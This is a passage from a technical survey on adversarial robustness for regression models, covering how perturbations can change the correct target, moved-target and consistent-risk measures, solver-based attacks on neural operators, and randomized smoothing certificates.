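Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that the minimax rate has a third term for models that fit the data exactly. This term is the expected value, averaged over all inputs x, of the largest squared noise at any training point within the attacker's reach. When the attack radius r is very small, the term is proportional to nr^d, which is roughly the number of training points within reach of a typical input. Once that number is about one or more,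 the error no longer goes to zero as the data set grows. At still larger radii, the error increases with n, because having more training points within reach makes it more likely that one of them has very large noise. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". A model avoids the extra term if it is allowed to miss its training targets by a large enough margin, which grows slowly with n.

At a training point, an interpolating model outputs the noisy target y instead of f*(x). Unlike target movement, this is a mistake, so the moved-target error would also include it.

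In simulations with one input variable and 80 examples, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary smoothing method with an interpolating version. Without an attack, their average squared errors were similar, at 0.072 for the smoothing method and 0.093 for the interpolating one. When an attack could shift inputs, which ranged from −2 to 2, by up to 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827. With a different true function and shifts of up to 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 reduced the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

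They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 of the cars for training. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under an attack of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The errors under attack are measured against a fixed target, but a car that really was heavier would use more fuel, so part of each error comes from the change in the true target. That part stayed the same throughout training, and the ordinary error also rose, so the network was probably not just learning a steeper true relationship. The increase was smaller with all seven inputs.

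A penalty on slopes tends to flatten such spikes, so adversarial training with a fixed target can reduce an overfitted network's error on either measure, as long as it removes more false variation than true variation.

### Matching the truth at the new input

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in classifiers. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label, and the true probabilities can vary continuously with the input, like the targets of a regressor. Adversarial training compares the model's probabilities at x' with the true ones at x. By that comparison, a model that outputs the true probabilities at every input is not optimally robust, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox.

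Their solution is to require the model to match the truth at every x' in B(x), rather than to give the same output throughout B(x). The resulting measure, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), is the moved-target error applied to probabilities and averaged over inputs. The true distribution scores zero. In a test problem with one input variable, two labels and known probabilities, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true curve, while the same network trained on the fixed-target loss did not, even with 60,000 examples.

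Training on SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, but their estimates varied too much to be useful. They turned to bounds instead. For any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, let F be the average fixed-target error, M the average moved-target error and C the average target movement. Then

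|F − C| ≤ M ≤ F + C.

This is the earlier bound for single inputs, averaged over the data. The upper bound is a reason to use ordinary adversarial training at first, since reducing F also reduces the largest possible M. The lower bound shows when to stop. Once F is below C, M must be at least C − F, so reducing F further forces the model away from the truth. In the test problem, C was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, until F reached about that value. After that, F kept falling and M began to rise.

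Stopping at F = C does not guarantee a low moved-target error either. In the earlier table of four models, the target movement is 0.3, and the perfect model and the reversed model both have a fixed-target error of exactly 0.3, even though the reversed model has the worst moved-target error. Computing C also requires knowing f* throughout the perturbation sets, which Pang and colleagues did only because they had constructed the test problem themselves.

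On real data they kept the fixed-target objective but changed how it measured the gap between two sets of probabilities. The usual measure, KL divergence, does not obey the triangle inequality, so they replaced it with measures that do, such as squared error. Their models ranked among the best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But these were all classifiers, and the change offers little to a regressor, which normally trains on squared error already. Making real use of SCORE in regression requires some knowledge of how the target changes with the input.

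### A Bayesian defence on wine and energy data

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker always finds the worst input. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) instead model the defender's uncertainty about the attack with a probability distribution. They tested several defences on regression using Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of values. One defence trains on a random mixture of different attacks and plain noise. Another trains against a second network that learns to produce attacks. A third does not change training. When an input arrives, it averages the predictions for the training inputs that an attacker could plausibly have turned into that input.

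The table gives root-mean-square errors for predicting wine quality and the energy needs of buildings, with an L2 budget of 2. The combined attack alternates between raising the error and raising the network's uncertainty.

| Defence | Wine, no attack | Wine, PGD | Wine, combined | Energy, no attack | Energy, PGD | Energy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
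| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| Averaging over possible originals | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.17 |

The undefended wine model is clearly unstable, because wine scores run from 0 to 10 and no change in the correct answer could account for an error of 15. Training on a mixture of attacks or against a learned attacker removed most of this error with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered wines. Standard adversarial training did much worse, and on a third data set of Californian house prices it raised the error under PGD from 0.43 to 1.69. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because this version used one-step attacks, which are weaker than the multi-step attacks Mądry and colleagues recommended.

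The smaller errors are harder to interpret. A model that always predicts the average has the same error with and without an attack, equal to the standard deviation of the targets. The comparison does not include such a model, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from depending less on the inputs. The last defence looks suspicious because its error on wine hardly changes under attack but is almost 50% higher than the undefended model's without one. Arce and colleagues attribute this defence's lower accuracy on unaltered images to oversmoothing. In the energy data, an attack on a building's measurements may also change the energy the building needs, and the reported error does not separate this change from the model's mistakes.

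### When shrinkage is a fair price

A defender who expects falsified records can reply that the flatter slope is correct. The defence that averages over possible originals assumes that the target depends on the original input, which the attacker has hidden but not changed. Arce and colleagues show in a linear example how this assumption leads to shrinkage. The same reasoning applies to the slope of 3 when the true input x has a standard normal distribution and the record x' adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An unusually large reading is probably large partly because of the error, so the best estimate of x is x'/1.01. The best prediction of the target is therefore 3x'/1.01, or about 2.97x', which is the same slope that ridge regression gives with λ = 0.01. A model with a slope of 3 would respond too strongly to errors in the record.

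This is a good response for a surveyor faced with false forms. With one input, a slope of 2.91 also adds less than 1% to the ordinary risk, but the increase can be much larger with many inputs. In the example with 100 inputs, halving the slopes reduces the fixed-target risk from 100 to 90 but raises the ordinary risk from 0 to 25. The halved model has a lower average error than the exact one only if an attacker alters more than about 70% of cases.

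The right amount to shrink the slope therefore depends on how common attacks are, and using only attacked inputs in adversarial training amounts to assuming that every input is attacked. If only one record in ten is false, the best slope in the one-input example with noise is about 2.99 instead of 2.91. Defenders can allow for this by mixing attacked and unaltered examples in the right proportion, if they know that proportion and the attacker does not change it.

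The reply does not apply when the input has really changed. If adversarial training reduced the slope of a molecule's predicted energy by 3%, as it reduces the slope in the one-input example, every predicted force on the atoms would be 3% too weak, even though nobody had falsified the input.

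## Workarounds that use knowledge of how the target should move

Measuring the moved-target error requires f*(x'), the correct answer at the altered input, which an evaluator usually doesn't have. Partial knowledge can be enough, as when an astronomer knows which changes to a star's spectrum are unrelated to its temperature. An engineer may have a simulator that computes the correct answer for any input. Without either, an analyst can at least look at how much the target varies between similar training examples.

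### Hogg's three criteria

In November 2019 the astronomer David Hogg was looking for a definition of a successful attack on the regressions used in his field. For classifiers, he joked in the blog post *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), the definition seemed to be "The authors of the method are embarrassed". Ten days later, in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019), he proposed three conditions on a change u:

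1. Its L2 norm equals a small fixed number.
2. It is orthogonal to v, the gradient that one expects the true relationship to have.
3. It changes the model's output much more than a step of the same length along v would.

A step orthogonal to the true gradient leaves f* unchanged to first order, so the second condition allows only consistent perturbations. The third condition sets a tolerance by comparing the response to an irrelevant change with the response to a relevant one.

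In the distracted model, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂, while the true function is f* = 3x₁. The true gradient is (3, 0), so the attacker may change only x₂. The step u = (0, 0.1) raises the output by 0.4 but doesn't change the correct answer, so the whole 0.4 is error. A step of the same length along v raises the output by 0.3, so the irrelevant change has 1.33 times the effect of the relevant one. Hogg doesn't say how large a ratio counts as "much larger", but 1.33 probably doesn't qualify. If the false coefficient were 40 instead of 4, the ratio would be about 13 and the attack would clearly succeed.

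The third condition thus leaves out some real errors, and the second makes others impossible to detect. The reversed model, f = 6 − 3x₁, had the worst moved-target error of the four models compared earlier, but it ignores x₂, so no permitted step changes its output. Its error is in how it responds to movement along v, which the attacker is not allowed to use. The criteria can therefore detect a model that responds to an irrelevant change, but not one that responds wrongly to a relevant change.

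Hogg acknowledges that the main obstacle is getting v from a source other than the model under attack. He thinks this is possible when estimating a star's properties from its spectrum, but not in every field. If v is only approximate, the target can also still move somewhat. In the example, if the assumed gradient is off by 10 degrees, a step of 0.1 orthogonal to it moves the correct answer by 0.1 × 3 × sin 10°, or about 0.05. This is small compared with an error of 4, but it would be about half of an error of 0.1.

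### Attacks on stellar spectra

Huang, Martin and colleagues, a student group that Hogg helped mentor, attacked three models that estimate a star's properties from its spectrum: a linear regression, a Bayesian neural network called AstroNN, and The Cannon. The Cannon uses a quadratic function to predict the spectrum from the star's properties, and its estimate is the set of properties whose predicted spectrum best fits the observed one.

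The group altered 1,000 spectra with FGSM and compared the effect with that of random perturbations. They measured each model's vulnerability with a "sensitivity quotient", which is higher for more vulnerable models. At a step size of 0.01, the quotients were 6.92 for the linear model, 6.93 for AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon.

The linear model and the neural network nearly tied, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to neural networks. Huang and colleagues conclude that models that predict the data from the properties are more robust than models that predict the properties directly from the data. A plausible reason is that fitting a star's properties to a noisy spectrum largely ignores any pattern of noise that no change in those properties could produce. But the conclusion rests on only one model that predicts the data from the properties.

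The attack was also plain FGSM, which doesn't require the change to be orthogonal to an expected gradient. Comparing it with random noise doesn't correct for this. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of 100 inputs and the model is perfect. FGSM with a budget of ε moves the output by 100ε, while random changes of +ε or −ε to each input typically move it by about 10ε. The model is therefore about ten times as sensitive to the attack as to noise, even though its response is entirely correct. Hogg's comparison with a step along v would not count this sensitivity against the model.

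Hogg and two of his collaborators later studied an attack on the training data instead of the test inputs. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) notes that researchers measure the success of attacks on regressions in several ways, including the rise in prediction error and the distortion of the fitted slopes. It then shows that an attacker who adds one false example to the training data can do unlimited damage to an ordinary linear regression with more input variables than training examples. Because this attacker doesn't change the test inputs, their targets don't move and the ordinary error is the right measure.

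### Counting only consistent perturbations

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, turn the restriction to irrelevant changes into a measure of risk. For squared loss it is

consistent risk = the average over x of [ the largest (f(x + δ) − f*(x))² over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with f*(x + δ) = f*(x) ].

The permitted changes do not alter the target, so the formula gives the same result with f*(x) or f*(x + δ). A perfect model has zero consistent risk. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, the formula also includes the ordinary error, and the reversed model's errors now count toward its risk.

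For a linear f* with slopes θ*, the permitted changes are those orthogonal to θ*. Split the error in the model's slopes into two parts. The parallel error P is the squared error along θ*, and the orthogonal error O is the squared length of everything that points in other directions. With standard normal inputs, an L2 budget and no noise,

consistent risk = P + (1 + ε²) O + ε √( (8/π) · O · (P + O) ).

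The ordinary risk is P + O. An attack increases the weight of the orthogonal error but gives the parallel error no extra weight of its own. For the distracted model, P is 0 and O is 16, so an attack budget of 0.1 raises the risk from 16 to 18.7.

Donhauser and colleagues use this to show that fitting the training data exactly can harm robustness even if the data contain no noise. When there are more input dimensions than examples, many slope vectors fit the data exactly, and ordinary training converges to the one with the smallest norm. This vector usually points somewhat away from θ*, which leaves an orthogonal error for the attacker to exploit. The damage that Peng and Yang found in interpolating models does require noise, because it comes from narrow spikes around noisy targets. Ridge regression reduces the orthogonal error but increases the parallel one. The orthogonal error counts for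 more under attack, so a suitable penalty can lower the consistent risk even where it raises the ordinary risk.

A calculation from the formulas shows the size of the effect. Suppose θ* has length 1, the budget is 0.4, and there are very many inputs, twice as many as examples. The interpolating model then has P = 0.25 and O = 0.25, so its ordinary risk is 0.50 and its consistent risk is about 0.77. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.2 changes P to 0.33 and O to 0.19, which raises the ordinary risk to 0.52 and lowers the consistent risk to 0.75.

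That is a small gain. With eight times as many inputs as examples, the interpolating model has a consistent risk of 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always outputs 0. So the constant model can still score better under a measure that removes the unfair advantage it gets from a fixed target. It scores better here because there are too few examples to learn the true slopes, and a model whose output moves in the wrong direction can do worse than one whose output doesn't move.

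Generating consistent perturbations for training requires knowing nearly everything about the true function already, because the permitted changes all lie in the plane orthogonal to θ*, and that plane determines the direction of θ*. Donhauser and colleagues point out that such training recovers the true function when there is no noise. The consistent risk is useful for analysing methods on synthetic problems, but on real data it needs a separate source of knowledge, as Hogg's criteria do.

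### Consistent attacks in high dimensions

One definition of adversarial attacks on classifiers also suits regressors. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) assume that the true label depends on a continuous score g*(x). They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's label while g*(x + δ) = g*(x). This is stricter than keeping the true label, because the score could change a little without crossing the boundary, so they treat their error rate as a lower bound on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. For a regressor, the score is the target itself, so keeping the true target unchanged requires exactly this stricter condition.

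They define one error rate that counts every input the model gets wrong under a consistent attack, and another that counts only those it got right before the attack. For a linear model with slopes w and an L2 budget of ε, an unrestricted attack can move the score by ε times the length of w, while a consistent attack can move it by ε times the length of w⊥, the part of w orthogonal to the true slopes. For the distracted model, w has length 5 and w⊥ has length 4, so a consistent attack with a budget of 0.1 can move the score as far as an unrestricted one with a budget of 0.08.

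In high dimensions, consistent attacks can do harm even when the model is good. Suppose a model takes pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 numbers, scaled so that a typical picture has length 1. Suppose also that the model's slopes have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. With a budget of 0.1, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues gives a consistent attack on about 84% of pictures.

The same arithmetic works for a regressor. If the output has a standard deviation of 1, this model's ordinary error is about 0.14, and a consistent attack moves its output by about 1.4 without changing the correct answer. So target movement can't explain every large response, because a very accurate regressor can be badly wrong on inputs whose correct answer hasn't changed.

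### Correct extra examples can do harm

Some perturbations are consistent, meaning that they leave the correct target unchanged, as small rotations may. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows that adding such perturbed inputs to the training data with their original targets can increase ordinary error, even though those targets are correct.

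In one case, they fit the staircase from their earlier work with cubic splines, which are smooth curves chosen to bend as little as possible. The extra examples force the curve to lie flat on the steps that have training data, and the smoothest curve that does this deviates from the staircase on the rarely sampled steps further out.

They also give a linear example small enough to check by hand. Let the true slopes be (1, 0, 1), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest slopes that fit are (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest slopes that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second slope, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the ordinary risk rises from 1 to

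0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5.

The problem is the preference for small slopes, which splits the new information evenly between two input variables although one varies much more. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a remedy called robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs that are often easy to obtain. It first trains an ordinary model, then a second one that fits the perturbed examples and otherwise stays close to the first model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, with plenty of unlabelled inputs, the slopes that fit both points and change the first model's predictions least are (0.9, 0.1, 1), and the risk falls to 0.1.

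They prove that, for linear regression without noise, this method never has a higher ordinary error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is as low as its ordinary error. The proof requires the perturbations to be consistent. If a perturbation moves the target, the method trains the second model on wrong answers, as any other adversarial training would.

### Allowing for some movement

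The ideal of Nguyen and Raff, that a model's output should move no further than f* does, requires knowing f*, so they estimate the permitted change from the training data. For each training input xᵢ, the procedure is:

1. Find the nearest other training input xⱼ, and take the difference between the two targets, |yᵢ − yⱼ|, as the permitted change.
2. Draw 100 random points around xᵢ, no further away than β times the distance to xⱼ.
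3. At each point, compute how far the output has moved from f(xᵢ). If it has moved by more than the permitted change, add the square of the movement to the penalty. Otherwise add nothing.

The training objective is the ordinary squared error plus λ times the average penalty. If the most similar house in the data sold for $20,000 more, the predicted price may vary by up to $20,000 around this house without penalty. A variation of $21,000 is penalized in full, not just for the $1,000 excess.

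Estimating the permitted change from a single neighbour is unreliable. If the targets are noisy, two identical houses can have different prices, which makes the permitted change too large. The permitted change can also be too small. In the example with f* = 3x₁, if the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (1, 0.1), the two targets are equal. The permitted change is then zero, and the method penalises the perfect model for responding correctly to x₁. If the neighbour is (1.1, 0) instead, the permitted change is 0.3, and the method does not penalise the perfect model.

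Nguyen and Raff compared their penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises every steep slope regardless of how the target should move. The table gives mean squared errors on four of their data sets, with and without a PGD attack that could shift each standardised input by up to 0.1.

| Data set | No defence | No defence, PGD | Neighbour penalty | Neighbour penalty, PGD | Gradient reg. | Gradient reg., PGD |
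|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 37.3 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 | 1,760 | 1,910 |
| CT slice position | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 | 102 | 376 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 | 0.072 | 0.157 |

On Boston house prices, the penalty roughly halved the error under attack and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. On the murder data, the improvement was even larger, but nearly all of it also appeared without an attack, so it mostly reflects a better fit. On the CT data, where the target is the position of a slice along the body, the penalty reduced the error under attack but raised ordinary error by 54%.

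All the errors under attack are measured against the old target, a simplifying assumption acknowledged in a footnote. The test therefore ignores the target movement that the method allows for in training, which makes even the good Boston result hard to interpret. Prices there are in thousands of dollars, so if the ordinary errors are roughly normal and the output moves by about the same amount everywhere, an error of 48.9 under attack corresponds to a movement of about $3,500, and an error of 25.0 to about $1,400. The defence removed only false sensitivity if the correct price moves by $1,400 under such an attack, but it removed a correct response if the correct price moves by $3,500. The unchanged ordinary error is only weak evidence for the first reading, because features in housing data tend to vary together, and a model can have wrong slopes on such features and still predict ordinary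 houses well.

A model can do well in the malware test by giving nearly the same output for every file. The risk scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25 on every file, attacked or not. The neighbour penalty's error of 0.251 is no better. Gradient regularisation had the lowest error on these data, with a strength of 2.9, which is 29 times the value its theory prescribes for this attack. When Nguyen and Raff combined three defences, the error under attack was 0.194, but the error without an attack rose to 0.181, nearly three times that of the undefended model. The combined model has probably become close to constant, because its error is high even without an attack and hardly changes under one.

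### New answers from old ones

In some problems a rule gives the new target exactly. Turning a molecule by 90 degrees turns the force on each atom by 90 degrees, even though nobody has a simple formula for the forces themselves. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, build such symmetries into the definition of robustness. The attacker makes a small change to x, giving x', and then applies any transformation T from a known family, such as the rotations. The evaluator undoes the transformation's known effect on the output before comparing:

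the largest distance between f(x) and T⁻¹ f(T x') must not exceed the tolerance.

For rotations, the definition requires the predicted tilt to change by the angle of the rotation. Suppose a regressor predicts the tilt of a handwritten 7 within the picture. The original tilt is 30 degrees, and the attacker rotates the picture by another 2. A model that outputs 32 has no error, because subtracting the known 2 degrees gives 30. A model that still outputs 30 is wrong by 2 degrees, even though its output has not changed.

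However, Schuchardt and colleagues still require the output to stay nearly constant under the small change from x to x'. If an attacker shifts one atom relative to the others, the true forces change in a way that can't be predicted from symmetry, so a correct response counts as an error under their definition.

An evaluator can also work out the new answer to some mathematical puzzles. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) attacks neural networks that solve the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Finding this route from scratch can take very long, but if it is already known, an evaluator can sometimes add a city and still know the shortest route. The new route is the old one with the city inserted between two neighbours, provided that this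 adds less distance than inserting it between any other pair of cities.

Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so the shortest route has length 4. Add a city 0.1 below the midpoint of the bottom side. Inserting it between the two bottom corners lengthens the route by 2 × √(0.5² + 0.1²) − 1, or about 0.02. Inserting it between any other two corners would lengthen the trip between them by at least 0.30, so the new shortest route has length 4.02. A regressor that predicts this length should raise its output by 0.02, and the evaluator knows this without running a solver.

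With five such cities added to problems of 20, the network's routes were more than 2% longer than the new best ones. An old rule of thumb for building routes gives results 2.3% longer than the best on unaltered problems, so the network had lost most of its advantage over that rule. In a related test on logic puzzles, Geisler and colleagues trained a network on altered puzzles with correct answers. Its accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered puzzles rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. They argue that the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears when the answers to altered problems are always correct, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough training.

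This method allows only a narrow set of attacks. The evaluator can add a city that meets the condition but can't move an existing one, because finding the new best route would require solving the problem again. A network that passes the test may still fail on changes the test doesn't cover.

### Attacking the model's uncertainty

When no rule gives the new target, a simulator may be able to compute it. In *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) worked on networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They remark that adversarial examples are "not well defined for NN regressors", because even slight changes to a molecule change the correct energy and forces. A quantum-mechanical calculation can supply the new values, but it is too slow to run at every step of an attack.

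Their solution is to attack something that doesn't require the correct answer. They train five networks on the same problem and measure how much the predicted forces differ between them. Where the networks disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. The attack moves the atoms so as to maximise

(likelihood of the geometry) × (variance of the predicted forces),

where the likelihood falls exponentially with the predicted energy. This factor replaces the usual limit ε, and it keeps the attack away from molecules with atoms crushed together, which would hardly ever occur. Only when the attack has finished does the slow calculation run, once per altered molecule. The results join the training data, the networks train again, and the cycle repeats.

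They tested this on ammonia, starting from 78 geometries and adding 30 attacked ones in each round. A useful network must simulate the molecule's motion without letting it fly apart or collapse. None of the simulations run with the first set of networks stayed physically plausible. After two rounds of attacks, 83% did, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly distorted molecules. The first networks also underestimated the energy needed to turn the molecule inside out by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. After one round, the error was less than 0.25.

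These tests measure whether the model is useful, not its worst-case error within a perturbation set. Five networks trained on the same data may also share errors, which the attack can miss. The attack's search also depends partly on the predicted energy, which is unreliable in exactly the regions where the networks are uncertain.

Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, checked how disagreement relates to real error. In their tests on liquid water, the spread of the predictions was usually too small. They corrected it with the formula

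calibrated uncertainty = a × (spread)^b,

choosing a and b to match errors on examples with known forces. The attack then moves the atoms until the calibrated uncertainty reaches a chosen value, instead of pushing it as high as possible. When they computed the correct forces for the attacked structures, the average error was close to the chosen value. Without the correction it was about twice as large. The match held up to about 200 millielectronvolts per ångström, and beyond that the real errors were larger than intended.

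The researcher now sets the tolerance at an error large enough to learn from but still within the range where the estimate can be trusted. Starting from a single structure of liquid water, Cezar and colleagues obtained networks that all ran stable simulations after about 80 training structures with one design and 220 to 350 with another. An earlier water study they cite used 10,000.

Attacked structures are not typical, however. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) warn in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* that data chosen this way generally don't follow the distribution of the intended application, which can bias the model. The average error on such data is therefore a poor estimate of the average error in use.

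### The solver inside the attack

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, goes further and runs the solver at every step. Neural operators are networks that stand in for slow solvers of physical equations. Sun defines three attack objectives that correspond to the output change, the fixed-target error and the moved-target error, and accepts only the last as a measure of damage. The solver computes f*(x') for each altered input, so Sun does not have to assume that the target stayed the same.

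To find the worst input efficiently, the attacker also needs to know how the solver's answer changes. The gradient of half the squared moved-target error is

(J_f − J_f*)ᵀ (f(x') − f*(x')),

where J_f and J_f* are the Jacobians of the model and the solver, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. An attack on the fixed target leaves out J_f*, so it favours directions in which the model's output moves a lot, even if the correct answer moves with it.

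The table compares the three attacks on three standard problems: Burgers' equation (a simple model of one-dimensional fluid flow), Darcy flow (flow through a porous material), and the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional fluid. Each entry is the moved-target error at the input the attack found, averaged over 20 or 50 cases. The Darcy budget is the number of grid cells whose material the attacker may switch.

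| Problem and budget | Attack on output change | Attack on fixed-target error | Attack on moved-target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

For Burgers' equation, an eightfold increase in the budget hardly increased the real errors found by the two usual attacks. They moved the network's output further, but the solver's answer moved with it. The attack on the moved-target error found errors more than seven times as large at the same budget. An evaluator using only the usual attacks would have wrongly concluded that the network's real errors hardly grow with the budget. Holding the target fixed can therefore make a model look either more or less reliable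 than it is.

The training experiments isolate the effect of the target even more clearly. Sun trained two Burgers networks on randomly perturbed inputs, one with the old solutions as targets and the other with recomputed solutions. An attack on the moved-target error then raised the loss by 0.043 for the first network and 0.008 for the second, compared with 0.009 for the original network, which had no extra training. Training with the old targets thus made the network almost five times as vulnerable as no extra training did. Training on attacks against the moved-target error reduced the rise to 0.003. SCORE calls for this kind of training but had to rely on bounds for real images, whereas a solver makes the training possible.

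The method also has drawbacks. On Darcy flow, training on the attacks improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input but reduced it on the original kind. On Burgers' equation, the network trained on random perturbations with recomputed solutions had the lowest worst-case error on familiar inputs, while the one trained on attacks did best on unfamiliar ones. Differentiating through the solver also requires storing the intermediate states of the whole simulation. For the Navier–Stokes equations, Sun had the resources for only six rounds of training, after which the error had fallen on 1,015 of 1,442 test sets.

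A solver also only approximates the physics. The strongest attacks on the Burgers and Navier–Stokes networks added fine ripples to the input, and a solver that works on a fixed grid is usually least accurate on fine detail, so part of the measured error could come from the solver. Rerunning the solver on the worst inputs with a finer grid would show how much. If its output barely changes, the errors come from the network.

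## Guarantees that the output stays within a tolerance

A successful attack shows that a model is fragile, but a failed one proves little, because a better search might have found a worse input. A certificate covers the inputs that no search has tried. For a regressor, it is a proof that, at a given input x,

|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x' with ‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ R.

Here ε is the tolerance on the output, and the radius R corresponds to the attacker's budget. The simplest certificate is R = ε/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant. With the loose bound on K for AlexNet, a tolerance of 2 would give a radius of only 0.0000025.

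*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls a certificate sound but not complete, since an attack may be impossible even on an input that a method fails to certify. The paper also describes the usual way to apply a certificate, which is to check it at the input the model receives, which someone may already have altered. If the original input lies within R of the received one, the certificate guarantees that the output for the original would have been within ε of the output the user sees.

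### Where a classifier's tolerance comes from

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify classifiers by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy and taking a majority vote. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up at most p_B. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

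can alter the winner. The noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

Unlike a guarantee for a classifier, a guarantee for a regressor requires someone to choose ε, the tolerance on the output. A classifier's answer stays the same within the guaranteed radius even if the winning label drops from 90% of the votes to just over 50%, so no tolerance has to be chosen.

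### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing for regression usually replaces the vote with an average:

1. Draw many random noise vectors e, with standard deviation σ in each input, and add each one to x.
2. Run the original network, called the base model f, on every noisy copy.
3. Output the average, g(x) = average of f(x + e). This smoothed model g is the one the user deploys.
4. From the spread of the noisy outputs, calculate how far g can move when x does.

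The procedure requires no retraining and no access to the network's weights. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses the same construction for networks that predict trajectories.

The average changes slowly because neighbouring inputs share most of their noisy copies. If σ is 0.5 and x moves by 0.1, the distribution of copies shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation and still overlaps the old one by 92%. Only the other 8% can make the two averages differ. But if f can take any value, that 8% can make the difference arbitrarily large, so every certificate needs some limit on the outputs of f.

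One possible limit is the range of the outputs. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this case and explains why it works badly. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 100 and their average at x is 50. With σ = 0.5, the formula guarantees only that the average stays between 42.1 and 57.9 when the input changes by 0.1. The bound is the same whether the noisy outputs all lie between 49 and 51 or cover the whole range, because the formula ignores their spread. The bound also depends on the average at x, and if that average is 5, the same change could move it only to between 3.3 and 7.4.

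### Medians and trimmed averages

Chiang and colleagues therefore output the median of the noisy outputs, which a few extreme values hardly affect. At any x' within R of x, the median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs at x, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For R = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, these are the 42nd and 58th percentiles. If the outputs between these percentiles are close together, the bound is tight, however large the most extreme outputs are.

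Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Each coordinate of a box is a regression output. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, the limits on the median are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The certificate is centred on the deployed model's own output, the median, and limits how far it can move. But to score the detector, they compared the worst box within those limits with the true box in the unaltered picture. They accepted it if the area the two boxes shared was more than half of the area they covered together. A box of the right size can therefore be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still be accepted.

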